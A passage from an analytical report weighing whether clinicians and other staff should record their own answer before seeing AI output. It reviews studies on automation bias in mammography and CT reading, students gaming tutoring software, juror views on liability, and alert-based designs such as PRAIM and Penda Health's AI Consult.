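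The timings from Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles suggest the same. Even under time pressure, the group that answered before seeing AI output took longer than the group with no AI.

### Accountability and pride

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard on a shared task than alone. If people loaf when someone else will check their work, their first answers should be worse, because the AI serves as the check. But recording first answers could have the opposite effect, because the record shows who got what right and people may not want to look careless.

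Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated mammograms. Participants looked for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, and a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two people inspecting the same images.

In one experiment, where the second inspector supposedly couldn't see the first inspector's marks, first inspectors spent about as long on each image as people working alone and found no fewer targets. In the other experiment, first inspectors knew that their marks would go to a partner, and they spent 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072), but loafing would have made them spend less time than people working alone.

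People who saw a partner's marks from the start spent 7.0 seconds per image, significantly less than the first inspectors. Going first therefore seems to preserve effort better than going second. But the first inspectors didn't know how good their partner was, and earlier research suggests that people loaf more when a coworker performs well. A radiologist who knows that the AI rarely misses anything might therefore be more tempted to loaf than they were. Almog's participants still tried even though they knew that the AI was much better than they were, but they worked for only half an hour, while a radiologist would have to keep up the effort for a whole career.

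Field evidence from tennis suggests that professionals change their first decisions when a machine can correct them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studied officials who call a ball in or out without seeing the tracking system's assessment, which can later overturn the call. It found that officials' calls differed when they were subject to this kind of review. Officials can shift their threshold towards the error whose correction has milder consequences. A radiologist whose first answers are recorded might likewise start marking every doubtful spot, to avoid being shown to have missed one. Such answers would be real, but they would differ from those the radiologist would have given without the rule, and they might take longer.

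People can also keep wrong first answers out of pride. Almog told half of the participants that the researcher would use the video call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This did not significantly affect the first answers, which took 1.4 seconds longer (approximate 95% confidence interval −1.1 to 3.8) and were more accurate by half a percentage point. But when the AI disagreed with them, people who expected the review switched 6.9 percentage points less often than the others, who switched 79% of the time. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the others. Almog calculates that the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time.

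This is limited evidence about whether accountability improves first answers, because the review covered people's use of AI, not their first answers. Almog also used a task on which extra effort hardly helps, unlike reading a CT scan, where a longer search can find more. People who spent ten seconds longer on a picture were slightly less accurate, so even a strong wish to do well might not have changed much.

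### Students who skip the attempt

Students using tutoring software can often get the answer without doing the work, by asking for hint after hint or trying every option. Researchers call this "gaming the system". It is the closest well-studied parallel to a perfunctory first answer, because in both cases a person can get what they want with a few quick clicks.

For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 as they learned to draw scatterplots. Some students gamed the tutoring software, for example by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted a number. Gaming took up only 3% of the students' time, but the observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once. The true share is probably higher, because they watched each student for only about eight 20-second periods.

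The eight students who gamed most scored an average of 44% on the final test, and those who never gamed scored 78%. Much of that gap existed before the lesson, because all eight had done badly on the pretest. They still did worse than 24 students who started equally low but never gamed, who averaged 68%. With so few students, this difference could be due to chance.

The starting scores matter most for a human-first rule. The students who gamed heavily knew little about the topic, so they had little to put in a first answer. New staff and people working outside their specialty may be in the same position. If so, some answers that look careless would come from people who have no opinion but are required to enter one.

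A form that accepts "unsure" would separate honest guesses from lazy answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. Without AI advice or money at stake, they declined 17% to 44% of questions, depending on the experiment. With AI advice available, they declined at most 6%, although the advice was usually wrong. If a form had forced the unaided group to answer, many of their answers would have been guesses, and a log would not show which answers were guesses and which were lazy.

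Estimates of how common gaming is vary with the software and the way of counting. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students do it at least some of the time. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a study by Aleven and colleagues in which students using geometry software abused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one. In *TutorTrace*, 50% of 885 students used an AI teaching assistant's "See Solution" button at least once, and 14% used it on all three problems.

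Some of these students had good reasons. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue that a student who clicks straight through to the last, most detailed hint may be looking for a worked example to study, and that response times can help identify such students. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) notes the opposite problem, that some students avoid hints even when they need them. Similarly, a clinician might give an honest first answer and then ignore the AI.

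The software may affect gaming more than the student's character does. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites an analysis of a year of algebra lessons in which lesson features explained more of the variation in gaming than student characteristics did. Students gamed more when a lesson was abstract, ambiguous or unclearly presented. A hospital that finds many perfunctory first answers should therefore check the form before blaming the staff. People are more likely to take shortcuts when they have to rate 33 findings on every image than when they have to answer a single question.

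The rates themselves don't apply to hospitals, because clinicians are trained for the task, are legally responsible for the result, and have more at stake than most schoolchildren. But clinicians also have other cases waiting, which gives them a reason to click through that students may not have.

### Does effort fade with repetition?

People may put less effort into their first answers over time. If the AI usually agrees with the first answer, or usually turns out to be right when it doesn't, people learn that their own effort rarely changes the outcome. A low-effort answer also lets them see the AI output sooner, and any harm it causes is rare and may be discovered months later.

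People speed up over a session, but that alone isn't evidence of decay. In Cymek's experiment with hidden marks, the average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, with no significant fall in the number of targets found. People working alone sped up as much as people in teams, so the cause was probably practice or boredom rather than reliance on a partner. In the experiment with the robot, the time per image fell from about 19 seconds to 11, again in both groups. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that mammogram readers with no AI to rely on also sped up over long runs of cases.

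To detect whether people are putting less effort into their first answers over time, a service would need some staff to do unaided readings, with no AI output to follow, over the same period. If first answers got quicker while unaided readings didn't, or if first answers found fewer of the known abnormalities than unaided readings did, people would probably be relying on the AI output they were about to see.

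In Almog's study, the expected review had about the same effect on people's use of the AI throughout the 50 rounds. That result is about the decision to switch answers, and it doesn't show how much effort people put into their first answer. The half-hour session was also too short to show habits that might form over a year of cases.

### Incentives, audits and feedback

Paying people for accuracy makes them ask AI for advice a little less often. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, this cut the average number of requests for AI advice over six questions from 5.44 to 4.93 and raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. In another, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 and right answers rose from 11% to 16%. People still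 asked for advice on most questions, and they didn't have to answer before asking.

No experiment seems to have varied the reward for the first answer itself. Such a reward would discourage perfunctory answers more directly than a bonus for the final decision, which people can earn by copying a good AI. But it could also encourage people to look at the AI output early, or to defend a first answer after it proves wrong.

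An audit might work without payment, depending on what it covers. In Almog's study, reviewing how often people took the AI's advice made them worse at using it and did not measurably improve their first answers. White participants showed no response to the review, while participants from other ethnic groups sharply cut their use of the AI. That comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason not to judge staff by how often they change their minds. Auditing a sample of first answers for accuracy would better fit the rule's purpose.

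Whether a person or an AI does the auditing also seems to matter. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, 208 people each described 20 pictures for a bonus that depended on grades from either a person or ChatGPT. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade them spent 85 seconds on each caption, compared with 94 for those who expected a person. The ChatGPT group wrote more, but their captions were worse for a given length. They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, a rise of 9.7 percentage points. A worker who expects an AI to read the first answer may see less reason to write it without help.

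But human auditing is expensive. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each grading the captions, at a total cost of $6,480, while grading by ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day of one researcher's time. If each student graded all 4,160 captions, they spent about 47 seconds per caption, or half the time it took to write one. Auditing a random 5% of first answers at that speed would add only about 2 seconds per case on average. Auditing a CT reading would take far longer, because the auditor would have to read the scan.

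Classroom research has tested more remedies than workplace research has. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, review several of them:

- Murray and VanLehn delayed hints by ten seconds and advised students to ask only when they needed help. Students used fewer hints, but their overall performance didn't change.
- In two studies, showing students graphs of their own behaviour reduced gaming. Neither measured whether they learned more.
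- Baker and colleagues added a cartoon dog that looked pleased when students made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. Students who gamed also got extra exercises on the material they had skipped. Gaming fell and learning improved.

Vanacore and colleagues also analysed a trial of mathematics software in ten schools. Some students could get hints and feedback at any time, while others had to finish a set of problems first. Students inclined to game the software may have learned more when they had to wait, while other students did better with immediate help. Waiting removes the reward for a quick click because one careless answer no longer unlocks help. A service could copy this by revealing the AI output only after staff had decided a batch of cases, but they would then have to reopen cases they had half forgotten.

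In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, software gave students hints containing only part of the next step when it predicted they needed help. Students who got these hints were less likely than the control group to make hasty requests. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), a teaching programme reduced harmful uses of a chatbot but did not significantly improve average grades.

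These remedies mostly concern what people do before they get help. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, added a check to make sure that people read the advice afterwards. Participants predicted, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the facts the AI had relied on before giving a final answer. All participants had the same check, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The check tests whether people have read the explanation, which they could do without looking at the case again. It also adds a task to every case, including those where the person and the AI already agree.

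## What the extra time buys

Answering first protects people from some of the AI's mistakes, but it also makes them more likely to reject advice that is right. In the experiments that measured both effects, the two roughly cancelled out, so final accuracy barely changed. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error does.

### Putting a price on a first answer

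The net gain per case from a human-first rule, compared with concurrent display, is

net gain = (wrong advice no longer followed × cost of an error) − (right advice no longer followed × cost of an error) − (extra time × wage)

"Wrong advice no longer followed" is the share of all cases in which a person would have accepted the AI's mistake with concurrent display but reaches the right answer when they answer first. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and answering first raises people's accuracy in those cases by 15 percentage points. The share is then 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5% of all cases. A case doesn't count if the person rejects the AI's mistake but makes a different one. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, about a quarter of participants' choices were wrong answers other than the AI's, whether or not the design pushed them to think first.

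"Right advice no longer followed" is the share of cases in which a person would have accepted a correct answer from the AI but, having answered first, sticks to a wrong one. Most AI in use is right far more often than it is wrong, so even a small change in how often people follow right advice affects many cases. If answering first lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point in the 90% of cases where the same AI is right, the loss is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9% of all cases. That cancels more than half of the gain from the 15-point improvement.

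*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines "over-reliance" as switching from a right first answer to wrong advice, and "incorrect self-reliance" as keeping a wrong first answer when the advice is right. Both definitions require a first answer, so nobody can observe either one directly with concurrent display. To fill in the formula, a service would have to compare the final accuracy of two groups, one working in each order, separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

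Giving every error the same weight is a simplification, because a missed cancer and a needless recall have very different consequences. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) by 28%, and cut their reading time by 38% compared with unaided reading. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how many needless recalls are considered as bad as one missed cancer.

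The wage is also only a rough measure of the extra time's value. It is about right if a service can hire more people. If it can't, the time comes from other patients, and the real loss is whatever harm they suffer by waiting.

### Cheap errors and costly errors

Two examples show how much the seriousness of an error matters. In one, office staff sort customer emails by department, and a mistake means someone has to forward the email. In the other, radiologists search chest CT scans for lung nodules. Both use the AI described above, which is wrong in 10% of cases, with the same effects on accuracy. The 73 seconds is the difference Hsu and colleagues measured between the two orders on CT. All the other figures are invented.

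| Per 1,000 cases | Sorting emails | Reading chest CTs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | $2 | $5,000 |
| Extra time per case | 10 s | 73 s |
| Hourly wage | $24 | $180 |
| Errors avoided when the AI is wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Errors added when the AI is right | 9 | 9 |
| Value of six fewer errors | $12 | $30,000 |
| Cost of the extra time | $67 | $3,650 |
| Net gain | −$55 | $26,350 |

The email service loses about 5 cents on every email. Its errors cost so little that even a perfect first answer, avoiding all 15 errors and adding none, would save only $30, less than half the cost of the time. The rule would save money only if an error cost more than about $11.

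For the CT service, the time is a minor expense, and the result depends almost entirely on the first two terms. If answering first lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points instead of 1 when the AI was right, it would add 18 errors and avoid 15. The service would then lose $18,650 per 1,000 scans, mostly because of the extra errors.

A difference that small is hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 95%, each group in an experiment would need about 6,700 cases in which the AI was right, even if all the readings were independent. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that their experiment with veterinary radiologists had about a 60% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in how often people agreed with the AI. So where errors have serious consequences, existing experiments can't provide the figure needed to judge whether a first answer is worthwhile.

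The CT example also assumes that the service can pay its radiologists to work more hours. Over 1,000 scans, the extra 73 seconds add up to about 20 hours. Radiologists could read about 590 more scans in that time at the speed Hsu's readers reached with concurrent display. If those scans would otherwise wait for weeks, $3,650 is far too low an estimate of what the extra time is worth.

### Why accuracy hardly changes

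In the meal experiment, the two effects nearly cancelled. The think-first designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, but by only 1 point overall. The think-first groups must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Across all questions, the gain was worth nearly 5 points (0.25 × 19) and the loss nearly 4 (0.75 × 5).

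Weighting errors by their size gives the same result. Buçinca and colleagues also recorded how much carbohydrate each chosen swap removed. When the AI was wrong, the average reduction was 3% with immediate advice and 11% with the think-first designs, but across all questions the averages were 36% and 35%, respectively.

The meal figures pool three think-first designs, but the veterinary experiment tested the human-first order on its own. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the reference diagnoses are most reliable, the human-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the concurrent group 62%. When the AI was right, the human-first group was right 94% of the time and the concurrent group 96%. With those differences, answering first would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were wrong a third of the time. Across all findings, the AI was wrong only 6% of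 the time, and at that rate answering first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. Given the standard errors, all of these differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 90% in the human-first group and 91% in the concurrent group.

Other comparisons of the two orders also found little change in final results. In Swaroop's alien puzzles, people who answered first followed bad advice less often but scored about the same, and the physicians in Everett's trial were about equally accurate in either order. Fogliato and colleagues cite two more experiments, both with members of the public. Green and Chen found that predictions improved marginally when people answered first, and Fogliato's group found no difference in an earlier experiment.

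This is probably because answering first makes people follow the AI less often without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so the groups that followed it most did best. The study did not vary whether people answered before seeing the advice, but if answering first only makes them less willing to follow the AI, it would reduce accuracy in the same way. It would help if the AI were less accurate than the people using it, or if they could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

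The order may also matter least where errors do the most harm. When the AI flagged a finding that was not urgent, the veterinary radiologists reported it 76% of the time with concurrent display and 65% of the time after answering first. For findings that needed immediate care, they did so 67% and 65% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into urgent findings in either order. If so, answering first adds little in the most dangerous cases because people are already careful with them.

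### When the AI misses a cancer

The strongest recent reason to have people answer before seeing AI output comes from *Automation bias in action*, a mammography study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. The researchers chose the cases to include many AI mistakes. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

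On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, a drop from ten cancers found to five or six.

Eye tracking suggests that the readers searched these mammograms less thoroughly with AI. They made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. That is plausible, but over a 25-second reading the difference amounts to less than one fixation, which hardly seems enough to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of ten. The readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

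The AI's false marks did less harm. On the 14 mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, and fixations shortened slightly, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. One example in AuntMinnie's report may help explain why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the AI displayed three marks. The marks' scores of 35, 35 and 10 may have reassured the readers.

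The readers could also have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms simply because they had become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. The AI round always came second, and no group read the mammograms unaided twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from such a change. The readers were also new to the AI, which came from a single company, and the test included very few normal mammograms without marks.

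The study compared reading with AI to reading without it, so it didn't test whether answering first would prevent the harm it found. A reader who answered first would presumably find about ten of the 14 cancers, as the unaided readers did, but might drop some of them after seeing that the AI had marked nothing.

The results also don't show how often the harm would occur in practice, because AI misses are much rarer in ordinary screening. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of those cancers. If readers' sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed fell by 32 points, they would miss about one more cancer for every 5,200 women screened. If a first answer took an extra 20 seconds per woman and prevented all of these additional misses, the service would spend about 29 hours of reading for each extra cancer found, or $5,200 at the invented wage of $180 an hour.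 Many services would gladly pay that. But this is the best case, because it ignores any cancers that readers would miss by rejecting the AI's correct marks.

Those correct marks are valuable. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025), an eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. Gommers considers the risk from wrong advice relatively low, because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. The group is also studying when radiologists should see the AI's information, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

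### Does answering first protect mammogram readers?

Filippo Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan has tested wrong AI advice in both orders. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and then with AI that also showed heatmaps of the areas behind its recommendation, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks.

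When the altered advice came before the radiologists made their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came afterwards, they abandoned a correct first answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is −8 to 12 percentage points, and accounting for there being only six readers would widen it, so answering first may not have protected them.

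Unlike the first rate, the second counts only correct first answers that a radiologist gave up, so it leaves out cases in which the first answer was already wrong. The final error rates in the two orders could therefore differ by more or less than 2 points.

These radiologists changed their first answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists, who changed only 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Moving a mammogram up or down by one category may feel like a smaller concession than reversing a yes-or-no finding. The difference matters for the formula because the extra time is largely wasted if people never revise, and so lose the benefit of right advice, or if they revise too easily to get much protection from wrong advice.

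Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". In the group's experiment, heatmaps made far more difference than whether the AI advice came first or second. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings when it came first and 17.2% when it came second. However, the heatmap session came last, so practice may have contributed to the difference attributed to heatmaps.

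If answering first does help, it probably helps junior staff most. When the altered advice came first, the least experienced of Pesapane's radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger gap. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggested categories for 50 mammograms, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. Both groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right. But junior staff are also the most likely to answer wrongly at first and need the AI's help to correct the mistake.

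### What jurors think of reading twice

A first answer may also protect the radiologist in court. Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 mock jurors to judge an invented case (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, *Nature Health*, March 2026). A 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain CT. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

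Half of the jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others learned that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Most jurors in both groups decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, but the share was lower among those told about two readings (74 of 140, or 53%) than among those told about one (106 of 142, or 75%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 11 to 33 percentage points.

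The jurors read about only one case, in which the AI was right. They might have reacted differently if the AI had been wrong, especially if a radiologist had recorded the bleed and then deleted it because the AI showed nothing. The two versions of the story also differed in both the number of readings and their order, so a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's flag visible might have seemed just as careful. Each juror answered a single yes-or-no question alone, whereas a real jury hears evidence from both sides and deliberates.

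Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice will take longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something, and that each practice has to weigh the time against the protection. The formula can include this protection as another gain. Suppose that losing a lawsuit over a missed finding costs $1 million, and that a first answer lowers the chance of losing by the full 22 points. At $180 an hour, an extra 73 seconds costs $3.65 per scan. Legal protection alone would cover this only if more than about one scan in 60,000 led to such a lawsuit. Most malpractice cases settle, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out, so the saving would depend on how much lawyers adjusted their offers.

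Radiologists can also reduce their liability without spending more time on each scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when jurors also learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. Bernstein says knowing the AI's error rate also made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it.

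Fear of blame also affects patients. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement will be used against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. If recording a first answer made radiologists less afraid to overrule a false mark, part of its value would be sparing patients some of those tests. The juror study didn't examine how radiologists behave, so this remains a possibility.

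### Independent opinions and lasting skills

Recording an answer before seeing AI output can be valuable even if it doesn't make the individual reader more accurate. Many breast screening services have two people read each mammogram because one may catch what the other misses. If both see the same AI output at the start, they are more likely to make the same mistake. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement among radiologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.55 when radiologists saw the AI output from the start and 0.49 when they answered first. Some of the extra agreement may be harmless, because people who are right also agree with one another. The researchers expected wrong AI advice to divide the group that saw it from the start on certain findings, but they found no sign that it had.

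First answers can also help a service notice that its AI has become less accurate. In an editorial on the mammography study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Clauser recommends testing the AI regularly on a separate set of local cases. A rise in disagreements between first answers and the AI would be an earlier warning, and the service would already have the data. With concurrent display, some of those disagreements would never appear, because people would follow the AI.

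The experiments with physicians and veterinary radiologists did not test whether answering before seeing AI output preserves people's skills. Testing that would require assigning staff to answer either before or after seeing the output for a long period, then testing them without AI. The closest evidence is Kumar's experiment, in which mathematics students learned more when they tried the problems first. But learning something new is different from keeping a skill after years of practice, so a service can't use this result to count skill retention as a benefit of answering first.

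## Ways to get a first answer at lower cost

Most ways of reducing the burden of a human-first rule cut the time people spend recording answers or reading AI output. They don't shorten the unaided look at the case, which usually takes the longest. A service can limit the time this adds only by asking for fewer first answers, or by asking for them while people are waiting for something else.

### A shorter record

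The shortest useful first answer is one click and a confidence rating. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, participants chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before they saw any AI advice. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues had to write far more.

The confidence rating recovers some of the detail that a single click leaves out. Suppose a radiologist marks a scan as normal with a confidence of 6, sees the AI output, and keeps that answer but lowers the confidence to 3. The revision rate would count this as no change, although the AI had an effect. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) therefore measures both the change in people's confidence and how often they switch to the AI's suggestion.

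A click doesn't show where the radiologist saw something or why. If the radiologist clicks "nodule" because of a spot in the right lung and the software has marked one in the left, the two appear to agree. A click is also the easiest kind of answer to enter without thinking.

A short first answer, such as a click with a confidence rating, saves the most time when the radiologist would otherwise write the full report twice. Suppose the report takes 60 seconds and the click takes 5. Writing the report both before and after seeing the AI output takes 120 seconds, while clicking first and writing the report afterwards takes 65. But if the software keeps the first report as the final one unless the radiologist edits it, writing the report first takes 60 seconds plus any edits, so the click saves little or no time. No study appears to have compared how long short and full first answers take.

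### Showing AI output only when it disagrees

When the AI output matches a person's first answer, reading it takes time and rarely changes anything. Software can compare the two and show the output only if they differ. People still have to look at every case and record an answer, but they read AI output for only a few.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the largest test of this idea, PRAIM, a study of breast screening at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists could choose to read mammograms in a viewer with an AI "safety net". If a radiologist marked an examination as unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist had to reconsider the examination and accept or reject the alert.

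| Examinations in the AI group | Number | Share of all 260,739 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist had marked it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Woman had a recall for further tests | 541 | 0.2% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 0.08% |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and there was one cancer for every 11 alerts. The study counts all 204 cancers as ones that screening would otherwise have missed. That count may be slightly too high, because two radiologists read every examination and the other one may have caught some.

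The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, 30 seconds for those on which the AI gave no confident verdict, and 16 seconds for those it tagged as normal. Even if the alert accounted for all 99 seconds, it would add less than a second per examination averaged over the whole group. This estimate is rough, because a median doesn't show how long the longest reviews took. Recording the first answer took no extra time, because radiologists have to classify every examination anyway.

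PRAIM was only partly a human-first workflow, because the AI's "normal" tags were visible in the worklist before anyone opened the examination. These tags covered 59% of the AI group. Radiologists knew the AI's result for those examinations before reading them, which probably helps explain the 16 seconds. Some radiologists also read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to another viewer for the rest, where they could not receive alerts. They did so because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together for part of the study, and because colleagues who used different viewers had trouble displaying each other's annotations.

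The safety net also gave no alert when a radiologist found something suspicious in an examination that the AI had tagged as normal. In the AI group, 8,032 such examinations went to a consensus conference, where several radiologists discuss a case. These led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. An alert for these examinations might have prevented some of the 1,885 recalls that found no cancer, but it would have appeared more than three times as often as the existing alert. It might also have led radiologists to dismiss some of the 20 cancers.

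A service can have someone else review the cases where the AI disagrees with the first answer. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes breast screening clinics in Hungary where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, another radiologist reviewed it with the AI's marks. The first two never saw the AI output, so it couldn't influence them, but the clinics had to pay for another person's time.

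In about seven months of routine use, the clinics needed 1,186 extra reviews, on 7.4% of cases, and found 11 more cancers, or one for every 108 reviews. Ng and colleagues also simulated a stricter threshold, which would have cut the reviews to 457 and still found 10 of the 11. The number of extra reviews therefore depends largely on the threshold, which a service can adjust.

### When disagreement is common

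Alerts are much more frequent when the AI checks a whole consultation than when it checks a single yes-or-no decision. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its patient records. Each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a language model checks the notes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the clinician must read and acknowledge.

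*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. At the start, 45% of visits with the tool had a red warning on the first check of at least one field, and by the end 35% did. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their median time with a patient was 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for those without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the advice.

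A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no such delay. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without AI Consult. The two studies may have timed visits differently, or clinicians may have become used to the warnings. The rate of treatment failure within 14 days didn't differ significantly either. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of it and ignored 23%. Both studies compared the tool with no AI, so they don't show how much time the tool saves compared with displaying advice on every visit.

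A display that appears only on disagreement needs some sign that the comparison has finished, or people may lose time waiting for it. In an early version of AI Consult, nothing appeared when the model found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still on its way. Penda added the green tick to tell them they could move on. It also had to speed up the software, because the checks became slow when many clinicians used them at the same time.

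Alerts can also replace a sound first answer with a worse one. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's first notes. Showing advice only when it disagrees with the clinician doesn't solve this problem, because harmful advice often contradicts a clinician who was right.

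### Asking on some cases only

A service could ask for a first answer on a random tenth of cases and use concurrent display for the rest. This cuts every part of the added time by about 90%, but it also removes the protection against wrong advice in the other nine-tenths of cases. It is therefore mainly useful for measuring how well people judge cases without AI.

The sample has to be large enough to show a decline in accuracy. Someone who reads 100 cases a day and gives a first answer on 10 of them would give 200 in a month of 20 working days. If 80% of those are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 percentage points either way. A month of sampling would show a large decline in one person's accuracy but could easily miss a small one. For rare conditions such as breast cancer, 200 cases would contain one or two cancers at most, so the service would have to pool results from many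 readers or add cases with known answers.

Asking for a first answer on high-stakes cases instead of random ones spends time where an error would do most harm. But a service has to identify those cases before anyone has looked at them, perhaps from the patient's symptoms or the reason for the scan. The results also wouldn't represent ordinary work, so a service that wants to measure that as well as prevent harm would need a random sample too.

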